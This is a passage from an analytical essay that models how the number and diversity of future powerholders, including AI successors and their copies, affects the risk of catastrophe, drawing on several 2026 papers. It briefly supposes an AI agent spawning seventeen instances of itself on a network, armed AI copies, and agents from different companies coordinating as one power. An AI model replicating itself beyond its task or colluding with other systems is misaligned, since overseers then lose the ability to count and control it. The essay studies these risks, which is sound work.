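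| Rate of destroyers | Best number of powerholders | Expected value at that number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 | 25% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 24,000 | 72% |
| 1 in 1 million | 46,000 | 95% |
| 1 in 100 million | 92,000 | 99.9% |

Making destroyers 10,000 times rarer, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million, raises the best number of powers only about thirteenfold. The rate of good agents matters more. If 1 person in a million is a destroyer, the best number is about 50 when 1 person in 4 is good and about 690,000 when 1 in a million is good. Both rates of good people are consistent with Forethought's guesses about bodhisattvas.

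The peak is also broad. If 1 in 10,000 agents is good and 1 in a million is a destroyer, any number of powerholders from 20,000 to 200,000 gives more than 80 per cent of the maximum value, but ten give only 0.1 per cent. Forethought similarly concludes from its own models that preventing coups by small groups matters more than preventing milder concentrations of power, such as growing wealth inequality. If some authority could reliably stop destroyers, d would be zero, and no number of powerholders would be too large.

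### What the models leave out

The models draw powerholders at random from living people, but people who seize power together will usually share a background and an ideology, as Forethought admits. If 10,000 powerholders formed 100 groups, and the members of each group all thought alike, they would count as only 100 draws. If 1 in 10,000 people were good agents, the chance of having at least one would then be about 1 per cent instead of 63 per cent.

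The models also assume a correct moral view, which Forethought's essay defines as the one its author would endorse on reflection. On the reflective reading of error, people who reflect differently may each have a different correct view. They would then disagree about which powers have the right values, and would calculate different best numbers of powers. The essay also assumes that the correct view values each extra galaxy as much as the last. If later galaxies mattered less, dividing the future among several moral views would lose less value, and diversity would be worth more.

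The auction model assumes that nobody's values or growth rates change. If the rivals skipped reflection and grew faster, the bodhisattvas' share would shrink, no matter how many powerholders there were at the start.

The models draw the powerholders only once. If powers replace or redesign themselves, any new version might be a destroyer. With 46,000 powerholders and a destroyer rate of 1 in a million, the chance of at least one destroyer is about 4.5 per cent in a single draw and about 99 per cent over 100 draws. Later draws would also produce more good agents, but these would not help if a destroyer had come first.

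Ordinary war is missing too, although Forethought lists conflict among the costs of diversity. Ten sovereign powers form 45 pairs, and 10,000 form about 50 million. If each pair had a one-in-a-million chance of going to war in any year, ten powers would have a war about once in 22,000 years, and 10,000 powers would have about 50 a year. Powers far apart in space would fight less often than this assumes. Even so, 10,000 is much more plausible as the number of people with a say in one political order than as the number of separate armies.

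### Copies and the count of powers

AI successors may be harder to count than human powerholders, who each have a separate body and history. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, describes a hypothetical agent that starts seventeen instances of itself to work on a computer network. There may be one agent or seventeen, depending on whether the law counts models, running instances or groups with a common goal. A copy might have only the original's weights (the numbers a model acquires in training), or it might also have the original's instructions and full conversation history. An agent whose weights and instructions keep changing may eventually become a different agent.

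*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) faces the same difficulty. Counting one individual per piece of hardware fails when one machine runs several models. Counting computation avoids the question of identity, but a civilization could double its computation without gaining a new point of view.

How we should count powers depends on what we want to judge. For the risk of destruction, we should count the agents that could act without anyone stopping them. Seventeen copies of one AI, each with its own weapon, are then seventeen separate dangers, though related ones, because a flaw in the original would affect them all. A civilization's chance of noticing its errors depends instead on how many outlooks it contains, and under the effective-number formula seventeen near-copies count as little more than one.

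Suppose that 10,000 powers are copies of five trained models and keep the values of their originals. The civilization then has only five independent draws from which to get a good agent. If each draw has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing one, the chance of having at least one is about 0.05 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for 10,000 independent draws. The civilization is also less likely to include a destroyer, but if one of the five models is a destroyer, there could be about 2,000 copies of it.

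Five models from different companies may not have five different outlooks. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) tested ten leading models on 3,000 real-world dilemmas. The pattern of values behind their choices was almost identical, with a correlation of 0.99 or more for every pair of models. The correlation compares overall patterns across ten broad values, so the models could still have disagreed about particular dilemmas. It is also a poor measure of how strongly each model holds a value.

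By contrast, *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) surveyed the moral attitudes of models from most major developers and found that they relied on different moral concerns from one another and from a representative sample of people. The differences grew as the models became more capable. If that continues, successors from different developers might have more distinct outlooks than current models do. But surveys are weak evidence of how a model will act. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, the values that models reported on a questionnaire had a correlation of only 0.32 with the values in their choices. The correlation for humans was only slightly higher, at 0.41.

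Agents' behavior can also be a misleading guide to how many independent powers there are. *How to Count AIs* points out that two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals, or differently while pursuing the same one. Agents from different companies can work together so smoothly that they act as one power.

The makers of AI successors can decide how varied the minds will be without having to give each kind of mind its own army. Ten sovereign powers with a thousand kinds of mind each would have as many outlooks as 10,000 powers with one kind each, but only about a millionth as many pairs that could go to war.
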